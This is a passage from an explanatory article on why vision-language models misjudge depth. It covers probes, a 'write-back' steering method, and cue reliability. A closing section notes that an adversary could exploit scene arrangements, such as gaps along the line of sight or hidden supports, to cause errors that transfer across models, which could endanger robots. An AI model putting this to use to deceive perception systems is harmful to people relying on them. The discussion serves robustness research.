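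On the vertical conflicts, the probe gave the right order in 99.0 per cent of scenes, while Qwen3-VL-8B itself did so in 42.8 per cent. In photographs with the same kind of conflict, the probe was right 82.6 per cent of the time. Replacing the photographs with plain grey lowered this to 40.3 per cent, so the signal depends on the picture and not just on which objects the question names.

### Writing the depth back

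Zou and Marttinen strengthened this signal to see whether the model's answer could respond to it. Their method, write-back, runs the model up to a chosen layer and uses the probe to read which object is nearer. It then adds a multiple of the probe's weights to the numbers for that object and subtracts the same amount from the numbers for the other.

In the small example, adding twice the weights to A gives (4.6, 2.2), and subtracting twice the weights from B gives (−0.6, 0.8). The total rises from 1.0 to 5.0, and the remaining layers use the altered numbers. The method never uses the true depth order of the test scene, but it needs labelled scenes to fit the weights.

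Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy rose from 50.2 to 90.8 per cent on size conflicts and from 42.8 to 71.4 per cent on vertical conflicts. Random weights had almost no effect, and neither did making the change where the model produces its answer. Telling the model not to rely on the two cues slightly lowered its accuracy. Giving it an estimated depth map as well raised accuracy on vertical conflicts to 51.8 per cent but did not help on size conflicts.

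The method did not work everywhere. On vertical conflicts, accuracy rose only from 34.0 to 37.6 per cent for Gemma-4-12B and from 24.2 to 32.2 per cent for InternVL3-38B. In photographs, write-back lowered Gemma-4-31B's accuracy by 6 to 9 points in every condition and left InternVL3-38B's overall accuracy unchanged. It also lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on the CV-Bench depth questions from 95.7 to 93.5 per cent.

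Even where write-back helps, it may have little practical use. It raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score by 5.6 points on photographs with vertical conflicts but lowered it by 1.3 points where both cues were right. If a quarter of all pairs were vertical conflicts and the rest had no conflict, the net gain would be about 0.4 points.

### Two accounts of the error

Dan concludes that the models fail to infer the layout from the picture. Zou and Marttinen conclude that the model already represents the correct depth order, but that this has too little influence on its answer. The two accounts mostly concern different abilities, so they conflict less than they seem to. The models Dan focuses on usually identify the nearer object correctly but misjudge how far apart things are, which cannot be worked out from depth order alone.

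The phrase "already in the model" also needs care, because a probe may compute something that the model itself never does, as with the polka dots. According to Dan, *Decodable Is Not Grounded* (Liao and colleagues, 2026) shows that probes and edits can overstate what a model takes from the image. The grey-image test only partly addresses this concern. The rendered rooms contain fog and a light at the camera, so more distant objects presumably look hazier and darker. A probe could therefore infer depth from brightness and contrast even if the model had not judged any distance.

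In Qwen3-VL-4B, one of Dan's probes explained 93 per cent of the variation in the objects' relative depths. A program given only pixel measurements from the picture explained 95 per cent. The probe's success therefore shows that the contents of the picture reached the language model, but not that the model had worked out a layout.

Write-back is stronger evidence because it changes the model's answers. But it can also be understood as inserting the output of a small trained depth estimator into the model. It shows that the answers can respond to such a signal, but not that the unaltered model had formed one.

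Dan edited Qwen3-VL-4B and a related 8B model to swap the depths of two objects. At most 9.6 per cent of answers changed as intended, compared with up to 6.2 per cent for random edits. The write-back experiment had a much larger effect, a gain of 40 points. However, the edits differed in strength, and Dan's worked against a valid height cue, whereas write-back mostly pushed towards the truth.

As a third kind of evidence, Min and colleagues compared how a model's internal state changes between "far" and "close" with how it changes between "above" and "below". The two directions overlapped in every model they measured, which they take as a sign that the models mix up height and distance internally. But they used the EmbSpatial-Bench images, in which more distant objects are usually higher, so some of the overlap may come from the images. Also, the version of Molmo without extra spatial training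 had the least overlap, yet it was right on only 34.9 per cent of the questions where height was a misleading cue to distance.

No existing experiment answers this question for the errors on "fits". The companies behind Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini do not let outsiders inspect the models' internal features, and the two open models that Dan probed judged barely half the statements correctly even when given coordinates. Researchers would need an open model that reasons well from coordinates but still fails from the picture. They could then write corrected distances, not just the order, into the model and check whether its answers about gaps improve.

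### When following the cue is sensible

All these tests use scenes in which a normally useful cue is wrong far more often than in everyday life. A model that ignored such cues would lose useful evidence. When one object in a pair was clearly lower than the other in Zou and Marttinen's photographs, it was nearer in 76.3 per cent of cases. When one clearly looked larger, it was nearer in 58.1 per cent. In Dan's randomly arranged scenes of medium difficulty, the picture cues for the other four relations were right 82 to 99 per cent of the time.

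A cue that is right 76.3 per cent of the time deserves a weight of about 3.2 to 1 in favour of its answer. If a model also had an independent depth signal that was right 99 per cent of the time, that signal would favour the true order by 99 to 1. When the height cue was misleading, the two together would still favour the truth by about 31 to 1, so the model should almost never follow height. By this calculation, 42.8 per cent is a clear failure.

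But the model has no information showing that the signal is so reliable. The probe learned this from labelled scenes with fog in a small room. In real rooms, haze indicates almost nothing about distance, so a model trained on photographs should give it little weight. The balance is also closer in photographs, where the probe was right about 84 per cent of the time overall. Qwen3-VL-8B got 75.0 per cent of the vertical conflicts right there, which could well be a reasonable compromise.

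Dan's photographs provide a more direct check. If a model always answered correctly, its answers would correlate with a cue exactly as strongly as the correct answers do. When the question is which object is closer to the camera, height in the picture correlates at 0.71 with the correct answers and at 0.73 to 0.75 with the models' answers, which is only slightly too high. When the question is which object is closer to a third object, distance in the picture correlates at 0.60 with the correct answers and at 0.79 with GPT-5.5's answers, so GPT-5.5 relies on that cue more than it should.

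### What an adversary could infer

An adversary could learn from these tests which kinds of arrangement tend to cause errors, without access to any model's internal features. The clearest examples are gaps that run along the line of sight and objects whose support is out of view. Several companies' models make similar mistakes on them, so such a scene might also cause errors in a model the adversary had never tested. An optimised patch that works on one network, by contrast, often fails on another.

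A robot that mistook a wide gap for a narrow one would only turn back, but the opposite error could lead it to enter a gap too narrow for it. GPT-5.5 made that error too, accepting about half of the gaps that looked wide enough but weren't. Neither Dan nor Zou and Marttinen tested a robot or a vehicle, which would get more views of the gap as it approached. Supplying ground coordinates removed most of the errors in the rendered scenes, and Dan suggests getting the coordinates from a depth sensor or a map.
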